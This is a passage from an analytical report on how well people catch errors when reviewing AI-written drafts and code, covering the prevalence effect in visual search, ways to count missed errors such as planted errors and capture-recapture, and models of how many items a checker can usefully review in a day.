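What people spend their effort on also matters. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports a survey in which 71% of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. A reviewer who spends half an hour on a program's design may still miss one wrong comparison in its code.

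Whether effort or the ceiling matters more depends on how much people already check. The table again uses a mean search time of five minutes and assumes that skipped documents are as likely to contain errors as checked ones.

| Documents checked | Minutes on each | Errors found, ceiling 100% | Errors found, ceiling 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21% | 10 | 18% | 11% |
| All | 10 | 86% | 52% |
| All | 20 | 98% | 59% |

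When people check only a fifth of the documents, extending the same check to the rest catches far more errors, even if the ceiling is low. Once they check every document for ten minutes, doubling the time adds little, and a low ceiling accounts for most of the remaining misses. At the company He and colleagues studied, coverage was low enough that effort was more likely to be the limit than the ceiling, at least if approvals without a comment caught little.

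But extending the check to every document takes nearly five times as many hours. A reviewer whose workload doubles usually has the same hours as before, and the best way to use them depends on the curve. Suppose the reviewer used to spend ten minutes on each document. If understanding a document takes no time, they should spread their hours evenly, because they would find 63% of the errors by spending five minutes on each document and 43% by spending ten minutes on half of them. If understanding each document takes four minutes, they should spend ten minutes on half of them, because they would then find 35% of the errors, compared with 18% if they spent five minutes on each.

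Reviewers who have too little time may be using it reasonably when they comment properly on a few changes and let the rest through, particularly if they pick the riskier changes to check. Knowing how much reviewers choose to check can't replace the inspection-rate curve, because without the curve nobody can tell which choice is better.

### Setting effort by rule

An organization can directly set the share of changes that people review, anywhere from all to none, unlike the ceiling on how fast they can review. The *Level Up!* paper notes that guidelines from the security organization OWASP and the Debian software project require human review of every pull request. The company StrongDM forbids people to review the code in its AI-run software factory.

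Requiring attention is harder, as Paulk's finding about rushed reviews suggests. A reviewer can satisfy a rule that every change needs human approval by approving without reading. An employer could also set the number of minutes for each review, but that wouldn't raise the ceiling. Requiring reviewers to do something specific with that time, such as opening the source behind every figure, could both increase their effort and raise the ceiling.

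Adding AI reviewers doesn't necessarily give people more time either. Developers in the *Level Up!* survey who used AI for reviewing reported at least as much difficulty keeping up with the volume as those who didn't, although developers with the heaviest loads may have been more likely to use it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding instead of counting their reviews. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice and without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Such an audit would catch a team that approves everything without reading it, which a count of approvals would miss. No laboratory has tried it. Someone who can explain a program's design may also have overlooked a mistake in one of its lines.

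## Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

Reviewers who check every item may still find a smaller share of the errors as errors become rarer. The standard curve doesn't allow for this, because D(t) is the same at a prevalence of 1% as at 50%. If rarity lowers detection, a team that measures its curve on a test set in which half the documents are faulty will overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch in real work where one document in a hundred is faulty.

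### How rare AI errors are

How often an AI drafter makes errors depends on the task. The drafter in Lijo's experiment made no errors of its own in 140 financial briefs. If the briefs can be treated as independent, its error rate on that task was below 2.1%, with 95% confidence. But each brief needed only a few figures from public accounts.

Software fixes can be much worse. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review of 296 AI-written patches for real problems in open-source software. Most had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed the patches without being told whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68%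 of them. METR measured the AI patches against that 68% and found that maintainers would still not have merged about half of those that passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style. The AI systems also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments. Half is therefore probably an overestimate of how often current systems write faulty code. Still, the prevalence of errors can clearly be far above 1% in work that has passed automated tests.

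Newer models still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the top five models got 2% to 4% wrong. Their average score fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions is presumably lower.

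Prevalence also depends on what counts as an item. If each AI report makes 50 statements, and each statement independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, then 22% of reports contain an error. It's unclear whether the low rate per statement or the much higher rate per report would affect how often readers miss errors.

### Miss rates when targets are rare

Most laboratory searches used to have a target on half or all of the trials, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* points out. Targets are often much rarer in real searches. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

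In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, and the miss rate quadrupled, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. In a later simulation of airport screening, people looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, and misses again rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when prevalence is 10% or lower, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

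Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work, spread over nine months to keep cancer rare. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in the clinic than six of them did later, when they read the same 100 cases as one set, half of which had cancer.

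In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested several explanations. Participants watched dashcam clips and judged whether each one contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The experiments differed in what participants learned after each clip.

| Feedback after each clip | Clips with a hazard | Hazards missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right or wrong | 4% / 50% | 39.7% / 18.2% |
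| Right or wrong, after a chance to correct the answer | 4% / 50% | 34.1% / 18.0% |
| Only when they missed a hazard | 4% / 50% | 25.6% / 16.1% |
| None | 4% / 50% | 26.6% / 23.6% |
| Right or wrong | 1% / 10% | 56.9% / 36.6% |

In the last experiment, half of the 32 participants read a warning that people often miss rare events and that they should look hard for the hazards. The warning made no significant difference. The 56.9% is rough because each person saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence.

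Rarity seems to matter separately for each kind of target. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe a driving-simulator study by Beanland and others in which people took longer to notice motorcycles when motorcycles were rare and buses were common. Wolfe's group tried adding common targets to a search to help people find the rare ones, but this didn't work. Constantly finding untidy code in AI patches may therefore not help a code reviewer notice the rare patch that corrupts data.

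### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

When targets are rare, people inspect less of the display before answering that there is no target, so they respond faster and miss targets more often, as *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains. Eye tracking confirms that they look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

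When targets are rare, people also want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that this was the main effect of rarity in the search for guns and knives, where observers became less willing to call an ambiguous item a threat.

A checker who gives up sooner reduces the search time, t, but doesn't change the curve. A stricter standard for calling something an error lowers the curve's ceiling, A, because the checker dismisses some of the errors they come across. More time wouldn't help them catch these errors, but this isn't a data limit, because they already have the necessary information. The table assumes a mean search time of five minutes and a strict checker who dismisses three in ten of the errors they come across.

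| Minutes per document | Errors found, usual standard | Errors found, stricter standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 98% | 69% |
| 10 | 86% | 61% |
| 5 | 63% | 44% |

If a reviewer stops after five minutes instead of ten and applies the stricter standard because errors are rare, detection falls from 86% to 44%. Requiring ten minutes per document would then raise it only to 61%.

In the road experiments, participants missed a much larger share of hazards when hazards were rare. Every clip lasted a third of a second, so shorter viewing can't explain the increase. With full feedback, participants also raised false alarms on 1.4% of safe clips when 4% of clips contained hazards, compared with 8.6% when half did, which is consistent with needing stronger evidence before reporting a hazard. Wolfe's group forced people to respond more slowly, but this didn't improve their detection of rare targets.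 Where people choose when to stop, though, giving up early may matter more. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most errors in such searches to incomplete inspection.

Lijo's model already includes early stopping, because the best checking time falls as errors become rarer. People can therefore miss more errors when errors are rare even if the curve, D(t), stays the same. But a stricter standard changes D(t) itself, so a team would need a separate curve for each level of prevalence.

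### Why a stricter standard can make sense

Suppose participants judge 1,000 road clips, of which 40 contain a hazard. With their error rates from when hazards were rare, they would miss about 16 hazards and raise 13 false alarms. With their error rates from when half the clips contained a hazard, they would miss 7 but raise 83 false alarms. The stricter standard they used when hazards were rare therefore reduces total mistakes from 90 to 29.

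The stricter standard is better unless a miss does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm, as it often will when people check AI output. In Lijo's example, an escaped error takes up 590 minutes more than one the checker repairs. At the rates in the road experiment, the stricter standard would then save time only if each false alarm wasted more than about 73 minutes. Someone who checks a suspicious figure and finds it is right loses far less than that.

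### When the effect disappears or reverses

In some tasks, people count more ambiguous items as targets when targets become rarer. In experiments by Levari and others in 2018, participants judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants counted more of the ambiguous ones as blue. The same happened when participants judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

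Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference, since Levari's participants had received none. They had people judge coloured dots both with and without feedback, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through without announcing it. Once blue dots were rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more dots blue when they didn't. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that removing feedback didn't reverse the effect in people who had started with feedback.

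Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often, so they may suspect they have become too strict and loosen their standard. With feedback, people see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they tighten it.

Other experiments without feedback found no reversal. The participants who watched road clips without feedback on each clip missed about the same share of hazards whether hazards were rare or common, although they saw their overall accuracy every 60 clips. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who showed the usual effect with feedback and no effect in either direction without it.

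Even without feedback, people may miss more errors when errors are rare if they learn the rate in some other way. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. In the main part of these experiments, the students got no feedback, but the researchers told them the share of cancerous cells before each block of images. The students still missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were rarer, and at a prevalence of 10% they missed 51.1%. A reviewer who has read that an AI system is 99% accurate could be affected in a similar way.

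People who check AI drafts also get lopsided feedback. They usually discover a false alarm at once, when they look up a suspicious figure and find it is right, whereas a missed error may surface months later or never. Kosovicheva and colleagues similarly suggest that drivers, who often learn that they braked for nothing, could become less likely to respond to real hazards as a result. When they gave feedback only on misses, the gap between low and high prevalence fell from 21.5 percentage points to 9.5. They didn't test feedback on false alarms alone, which is closer to what a checker gets.

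People may miss some targets out of habit, pressing the "no target" key before they have thought because they have already pressed it hundreds of times. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that one study eliminated the prevalence effect by letting people correct their answers, but that later work found only a marginal benefit in difficult tasks. In the road experiments, most of the effect remained even when people could correct their answers. An undo button could help a code reviewer who approves a change out of habit and immediately regrets it, but it wouldn't help one who never noticed the error.

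### Changing what feedback shows

A company can choose which cases reviewers get feedback on, even though it can't choose how often its AI system makes mistakes. Epping and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Participants again looked for cancerous white blood cells. They got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and 20% of those showed a cancerous cell. For the other third, they saw the right answer after each response. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some participants and in 50% for others.

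When 20% of the feedback images showed a cancerous cell, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. Neither condition had a time limit.

The balanced feedback also raised the share of images with a cancerous cell, across both kinds of image, from 20% to 30%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing more cancerous cells. This may not matter to a manager, because inserting documents with known errors into a reviewer's work would both provide feedback and increase the number of errors the reviewer sees.

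Other evidence for this remedy is mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven changes in 2007, and only bursts of common targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, but they also raised false alarms. Participants in the coding-agent experiment caught more silent defects straight after a visible failure, which hints at the same effect. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read every case.

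Adding reviewers can increase the share of errors missed if they decide by majority vote. In the students' experiment, majority votes among seven people missed more of the cancerous cells at 10% prevalence than individuals did. Voting strengthens whichever answer most people would give, and at that prevalence the typical answer to a cancerous cell was "healthy". If three independent people each miss 51.1% of the errors, a majority vote misses 51.6%. If one objection is enough to stop an item, the three together miss 13%, though they also stop more correct items. Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

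Epping and colleagues had more success by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. With feedback at 20% prevalence, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other groups estimated the chance that a cell was cancerous, and the researchers corrected these estimates using images with known answers. The miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of only about 3%. Participants must have noticed something wrong with many of the cells that a yes-or-no vote would have passed. People applying a stricter standard can therefore pass errors they have half noticed, and letting reviewers report a 30% suspicion might reveal some of those errors.

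### What reviewers learn from their own catches

If 1% of items contain an error and a reviewer finds half of the errors, the reviewer catches one error per 200 items. At two minutes an item, that takes six hours and 40 minutes. Someone who checks items for four hours a day catches about three errors in a five-day week.

Reviewers who catch so few errors can hardly notice when their detection rate falls. If it halved, they would expect to catch one or two errors a week instead of three, but even with no decline they would catch no more than one in about one week out of five.

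Reviewers may also overestimate the AI system's reliability because they don't count the errors they miss. Suppose a reviewer follows Lijo's rule for the best checking time but estimates the AI's error rate as the share of drafts in which they caught an error. If the true rate is 2%, they start by checking for 4.3 minutes and catch an error in 1.2% of drafts. Taking 1.2% as the error rate, they cut their checking to 1.5 minutes and now catch an error in 0.5% of drafts. That is below the break-even rate of 0.85%, so they stop checking altogether, even though the true rate is still 2%.

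At a true error rate of 10%, the same habit is almost harmless, because the checker catches enough errors for their estimate to settle at 9.1%. With the costs in Lijo's example, the spiral happens only when the true rate is below about 3.4%. Real checkers may not revise their beliefs this mechanically, but the more reliable the AI system is, the more easily they could convince themselves to stop checking it.

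### Reading text may be different

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people making quick decisions about images, often hundreds in a session. A person who reads a contract or a program has to follow what it says, and often has reasons to read it besides finding errors. They may still give up early and skim the last pages, but they could notice an argument that doesn't follow even if such errors are rare.

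Of the tasks described above, judging research proposals is the most like reading for meaning, and people doing it became more willing to object as bad proposals grew rare. However, they were judging ethics, not looking for factual mistakes, and they received no feedback. If people who check AI text behave the same way, better AI systems could lead them to raise more false alarms rather than miss more errors. A code reviewer who rarely finds a real fault might begin to reject changes over matters of taste, which would leave less time for reviewing other changes.

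## Counting missed errors when nobody has the right answers

To learn whether readers miss more errors when errors are rare, a researcher has to know how many errors the text contained. A reviewer who reports 12 errors has found 92% of them if there were 13, but only 20% if there were 60. With AI output, a researcher can estimate the total by planting errors, auditing a sample, waiting for later failures, or comparing what two checkers found. Each method depends on an assumption about the errors nobody found.

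### Planting errors

If a researcher plants 50 errors and a checker finds 30, the detection probability for those errors is 60%. Applying that figure to real work assumes that natural errors are as hard to find as planted ones.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used planted mistakes to interpret a count of mistakes in published AI papers. Its AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In 60 randomly chosen papers it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263. The number it missed can't be calculated from the confirmed count without knowing what share of natural mistakes it finds. If that share is also 60%, the papers contained about 438 mistakes and the checker missed 175, but if it is only 30%, they contained about 877 and it missed 614.

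Material with planted errors can also contain natural ones. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 changes that were supposed to be clean. Most of the AI reviewers' objections to the supposedly clean changes were about real weaknesses. A researcher who scored the reviewers only against the planted defects would count those objections as false alarms.

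### Auditing a sample

An audit gives a few items far more time and expertise than ordinary checking can. Even if the auditors find only a random half of the errors, the share of those that the checker also found is a fair estimate of the checker's detection rate. But if the auditors overlook the same plausible errors as the checker, the estimate is too high.

Auditors are less likely to share the checker's blind spots if they redo the work instead of rereading it. *VADE* (2026) examined 133 defects in finance and law analyses that were found by reproducing the analyses independently. An AI inspector that read the same analyses alongside the evidence found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. Most of the missed defects were serious enough that fixing them changed the core conclusion. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, similarly argues that the only way to find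 an omitted authority is to redo the research.

The error count also depends on the auditors' standard. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 medical notes that three AI products had written from consultations. AI models proposed 5,898 errors that seemed important, and a panel of AI models then rejected every one that it could defensibly refute. That left 618 findings, and 31% of the notes had at least one. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 findings they sampled. But they also judged every rejected error in their samples to be a real failure, so the strict count left out real errors.

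Fox and colleagues then reviewed 1,295 of the candidates again under a lenient instruction and kept 79% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict one. Suppose a doctor had caught 100 of the roughly 120 candidates that passed the strict standard, and no others. The doctor's detection rate would be 83% by the strict standard and 10% by the lenient one. Anyone comparing detection on human and AI work therefore has to audit both by the same standard.

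Audits take a very long time when errors are rare. If 1% of documents contain an error, auditors need to check about 5,000 documents to find 50 errors, which takes 10,000 hours at two hours per document. Even then, a measured detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Waiting for later failures

A company can instead count the errors that surface after checking. Like a revert rate, that count includes only errors that somebody notices and traces back. Suppose checkers find 60 errors and another 20 surface within a year. The detection rate appears to be 75%, but if a further 60 errors never surface, it is 43%.

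Some errors also get past several people. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court filing that cited cases that don't exist. The lawyer who filed it and the trial court both missed this, and the court issued an order that relied on the invented cases. An appeals court later overturned the order. If nobody had appealed, the filing might have counted as correct.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of a second catch already have marks. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists the same calculation, with two reviewers instead of two catches, among the common measures for software inspection.

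Suppose one checker finds 20 errors and a second, working independently, finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first checker's list. The second checker found 12 of the first checker's 20 errors, or 60%. If that is also the share of all errors the second checker found, then 15 is 60% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two checkers found 23 different errors between them, and only two more seem to remain, for a total of 25. If there are another 15 errors that look plausible and that neither checker can recognize, the true total is 40, but the checkers' lists would be the same.

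| | Estimated total of 25 | True total of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First checker's detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| Second checker's detection rate | 60% | 38% |
| Share found by at least one | 92% | 58% |
| Errors still unfound | 2 | 17 |

A manager using this method would conclude that checking was nearly finished. The estimate's standard error is only about two errors, so the usual margin of error wouldn't correct that impression. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which errors each checker finds, but not for errors that neither checker could find.

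The method can fail even when every error is possible to find. If two checkers each find 80% of 20 easy errors and 20% of 20 hard ones, the estimated total is about 29 instead of 40, because both tend to find the easy ones. The estimate can also be too high if one checker concentrates on figures and the other on wording, because they will find few of the same errors even if together they find nearly all of them.

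*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) summarizes more elaborate versions of the method, which allow for differences in how hard errors are to find and how good checkers are at finding them. These versions can correct for a hard error that somebody occasionally finds, but not for one that nobody ever finds. They also need more people. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

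*Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) had four people look for natural usability defects in a software interface. Each found between 16 and 34, and together they found 72 different defects. The average inspector found 34% of this combined list, but the list leaves out any defects that all four missed. The simplest version of capture-recapture, which assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and all inspectors equally skilled, gives an estimated total of about 118. The average inspector's share then falls to 21%, and if some defects were harder to find than others, the true share was probably even lower.

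Planted errors make it possible to test the method against a known total. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts. Two separate reviews by the same AI model together found about 64 of them. In such pairs of reviews, both reviews found about 52% of the errors that either found. With that overlap, capture-recapture would estimate a total of at most about 71 errors, leaving about seven still to find, when 86 actually remained. Pairing that model with one from another company raises the estimate to at most about 103, still far below 150. These are rough calculations from averages, and Song's automatic matching may have counted some catches as misses, but the shortfall is large.

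Adding reviewers reduces the number of errors that all of them miss, but some remain. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers and found that six AI models together caught 83%, while the best single model caught 72%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

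### Planted errors and real ones

The cleanest comparison of planted and natural errors comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 AI models to judge code that describes electronic circuits. For 42 designs, the models judged a correct version, a version with a real bug from an AI code generator, and a "mutant" made by breaking the correct version with one small change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). The miss rate was about three times as high for real bugs, although the detection rate was less than four percentage points lower. Mahmud suggests that a mutant contains one visible oddity, while a real bug sits in code that was generated to look right.

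Another comparison found a much larger gap, but its two sets of errors differed in more than origin. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in AI conference papers. The best AI review system caught over 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. It caught only 16% to 26% of real mistakes in withdrawn papers, depending on how closely the review had to match the stated reason for withdrawal. The withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, but the systems were designed to review machine-learning papers. In a small audit, human raters also judged that 34% of the planted contradictions didn't fit coherently with the sentences around them.

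Lijo cites Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, for the warning that tests with planted defects can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones. That study tested AI code reviewers using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the typical planted bug was in a 5-line change, and the typical real one was in a 117-line change. Kumar and colleagues also counted every passage changed by a bug fix as a bug location, even though the fixes included formatting and unrelated tidying. The reviewers may therefore have missed far fewer real bugs than the low score suggests.

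A detection rate for planted errors means little without evidence that real errors are about as hard to find, because experimenters can make planted errors as easy or as hard as they like. In the small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers' detection rates for planted bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on the bug. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to reveal differences between the systems, so later versions also removed important information from the papers.

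### What people do with natural AI errors

All of these comparisons tested AI reviewers. People could be better or worse at noticing a planted error that fits awkwardly with its surroundings. No study seems to have compared how often people find planted errors and natural AI errors in otherwise identical work.

Some human evidence comes from natural errors alone. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had half an hour to build a model, with an AI agent's help, that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants needed a substitute. The agent tended to construct one from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which produced high but meaningless accuracy. Of the 15 submitted notebooks with a trained model, 11 contained this error. Only two participants, both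 experts in data science, noticed it. Participants also looked for planted flaws in a separate task without AI, but the two tasks differed too much to compare fairly.

In three X-ray experiments run by AI agents and a person, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the lower-level agents' errors, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). These percentages leave out errors that nobody found. They also don't show how well the person would have done alone, because other agents may have caught some errors first.

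People missed more than half of the planted defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, and more than half of the natural errors in Kaufman and Murali's. This is some evidence that planting alone didn't cause the low detection rates, although the tasks were very different.

### A fair stock of test errors

A better test would use natural errors that AI systems made on tasks with computable answers, with an expensive audit to confirm them. To compare these with human errors, researchers would also need a set of human errors similar in kind and difficulty.

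Collecting natural errors mostly requires a large number of drafts. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) had to use 46 planted faults because its AI system produced no faulty programs. At an error rate of 0.5%, researchers would need about 20,000 drafts to collect 100 faulty ones. A computer can compare that many drafts with the right answers, but people couldn't realistically audit them all. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can recover from mistakes, already uses errors that agents made while attempting tasks.

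Researchers could collect errors faster by using harder tasks or weaker models, but those errors may not resemble the ones that current systems make in ordinary work. Most of Mahmud's real bugs, for example, came from the older Qwen2.5-Coder models. Ma and colleagues instead chose a task on which their AI agent reliably made a particular error, which provides plenty of natural errors but nearly all of the same kind.

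Answer keys also need to be checked for errors. *Veritas* (2026) found defects in the official answer-checkers of six benchmarks, most of which made the checkers too lenient. In one set of 66 tasks, the checkers for six tasks accepted a wrong output. Mahmud found the opposite problem in 6 of 120 designs, where a supposedly faulty version worked correctly. Those six designs accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers seemed to have missed.

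Researchers comparing detection rates for human and AI code need to match the kinds of error, because people and AI systems make different ones. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used automatic tools to find defects in code. Interface defects made up over 56% of the defects in human-written Python, and AI-generated Python had a clearly different mix. Reviewers could therefore detect fewer errors in AI code even if each kind were no harder to spot there.

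Matching errors on difficulty is trickier, because researchers who chose human and AI errors that checkers find equally often would remove the difference they wanted to measure. They could instead match errors on how much work it takes to confirm them, such as how many sources a checker must open or how many calculations a checker must repeat. Any remaining difference in detection would then be more likely to come from how plausible the errors look.

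### The problem with computable answers

Tasks with computable answers are also the easiest to check. If a computer can recalculate a profit margin from a company's accounts, so can a reviewer with a spreadsheet. Reviewers could catch a much larger share of the errors in such tasks than in a legal argument or a business plan.

An experimenter can partly avoid this by withholding the accounts and giving the checker only the AI's report. The checker must then judge whether the figures are plausible, as people without sources often do at work, and the experimenter can still use the accounts to score every judgement exactly.

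This simulates missing evidence, but not expert disagreement about the right answer. The paper on legal AI contrasts searching a fixed set of documents, where the number of relevant ones can be known, with writing a new document, where there is no such set. For a legal brief, researchers would still need experts to redo the work and agree on what counts as an error.

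## Experiments that would find the throughput at which checking stops adding value

With a fair set of test errors, researchers could measure how many items a person can check in a day before checking stops adding value. They would first have to define "stops adding value", because three reasonable definitions give very different limits.

The most lenient standard is that checkers do better than people who haven't looked. Someone who rejects one item in ten at random will also reject one faulty item in ten. A check is therefore informative only if the detection probability, D(t), is higher than the false-alarm probability, F(t), which is the chance that the checker rejects a correct item after t minutes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they clearly met this standard.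 The people who saw bare AI answers to hard factual questions did not, because they rejected right answers more often than wrong ones.

A stricter definition counts costs. In minutes, the net value of checking one item is

qD(t)(c − R) − t − (1 − q)F(t)g

As before, q is the prevalence, and c and R are the minutes that an escaped error and a repair take. Each false alarm wastes g minutes. Checking stops adding value when it takes as much time as it saves, after subtracting the time wasted on false alarms. Suppose checkers match the experts, who catch 44% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct items, with c = 600, R = 10 and g = 10. At a prevalence of 2%, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 4.2 minutes. At 0.5%, it has to take less than about 18 seconds, because false alarms waste most of the time that catching errors saves. Lijo's break-even error rate comes from the same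 kind of calculation without false alarms.

The third definition covers a whole day's work. As a person checks more items, they spend less time on each, and at some point the total number of errors they catch might stop rising.

### Errors caught in a day

Suppose a checker divides T minutes equally among N items. With the standard curve and a ceiling of 1, the expected number of errors caught is

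Nq(1 − e^(−T/(Nκ)))

where κ is the mean search time. Adding items lowers the share caught but gives the checker more errors to catch. To see which effect wins, write x for T/(Nκ), the time per item measured in mean search times. Each additional item then changes the total by about

q(1 − (1 + x)e^(−x))

This is always positive, because e^x > 1 + x whenever x > 0. So the total keeps rising with N, towards a limit of qT/κ. On the pure exponential curve, there is no throughput at which the number of errors caught stops increasing.

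This is because the first seconds spent on an item are the most productive, since the checker can't have found the error yet. A checker who rushes through a very large pile spends the whole day on those first seconds. The table uses an eight-hour day (T = 480 minutes), κ = 5 minutes and a prevalence of 2%. Its last column adds a start-up time of half a minute.

| Items a day | Time on each | Share caught, no start-up | Errors caught, no start-up | Errors caught, half-minute start-up |
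| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 10 min | 86% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 96 | 5 min | 63% | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| 190 | 2.5 min | 40% | 1.51 | 1.27 |
| 480 | 1 min | 18% | 1.74 | 0.91 |
| 960 | 30 sec | 10% | 1.83 | 0 |

If checking an item requires no start-up time, going from 48 items a day to 480 roughly doubles the number of errors caught, which can't exceed 1.92 a day at any pace. But 480 items also contain about ten times as many errors, so the number that escape rises from 0.13 to 7.9 a day. If the company would have used all 480 items anyway, checking each one briefly is better than checking only 48 more slowly. The faster pace makes things worse if the company released the extra items only because someone was checking them.

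### Half a minute makes a cut-off

With the half-minute start-up, the total peaks at about 1.27 near 190 items a day, then falls to zero at 960, where the checker runs out of time just as they are ready to begin. If s is the start-up time and y is the remaining search time on each item divided by κ, the peak comes where

e^y = 1 + y + s/κ

For s = 0.5 and κ = 5, this gives about 2.6 minutes per item. A start-up time of four minutes raises that to 9.2 minutes, or 52 items a day, with a catch of only 0.67. Prevalence and the ceiling drop out of the equation, so a more accurate AI system wouldn't move the peak unless rarer errors also changed κ or the start-up time.

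The three definitions give three limits for the same checker. The daily catch peaks near 190 items. With Lijo's costs and no false alarms, the net value of a check reaches zero at about 54 seconds per item, or 540 items a day. The checker still does better than someone who doesn't look until the load reaches 960 items a day. A manager with 480 items a day should have this checker work on about 190 and let the rest through, because that catches 1.27 errors instead of 0.91.

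The curves with and without the start-up time are almost the same at ordinary reviewing speeds. At ten minutes per item, the checker finds 86% of the errors without the start-up time and 85% with it, a difference very few studies could detect. At one minute per item, the figures are 18% and 10%. The cut-off therefore depends on the curve at very short times, which nobody seems to have measured for AI-written text or code.

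False alarms can also create a throughput beyond which checking more items adds no value, even without a start-up time. If checkers wrongly flag 1% of correct items however fast they work, and each false alarm wastes ten minutes, the value of checking peaks at around 710 items a day. But the peak is very flat, and checking anywhere from 480 to 1,000 items a day gives a value within about 1% of the maximum.

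Published models of review capacity tend to omit the inspection-rate curve. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted checks of payments in the US food-benefit programme. Halving or doubling the five minutes that staff spend on each AI flag changes the cost, but the simulation assumes that staff correct the same errors either way. In *Flow-by-Flow*, the total review time that submissions require must not exceed the time reviewers have available. The paper describes this limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis. A measured curve would be one way to choose the review time required per submission.

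### What existing experiments vary

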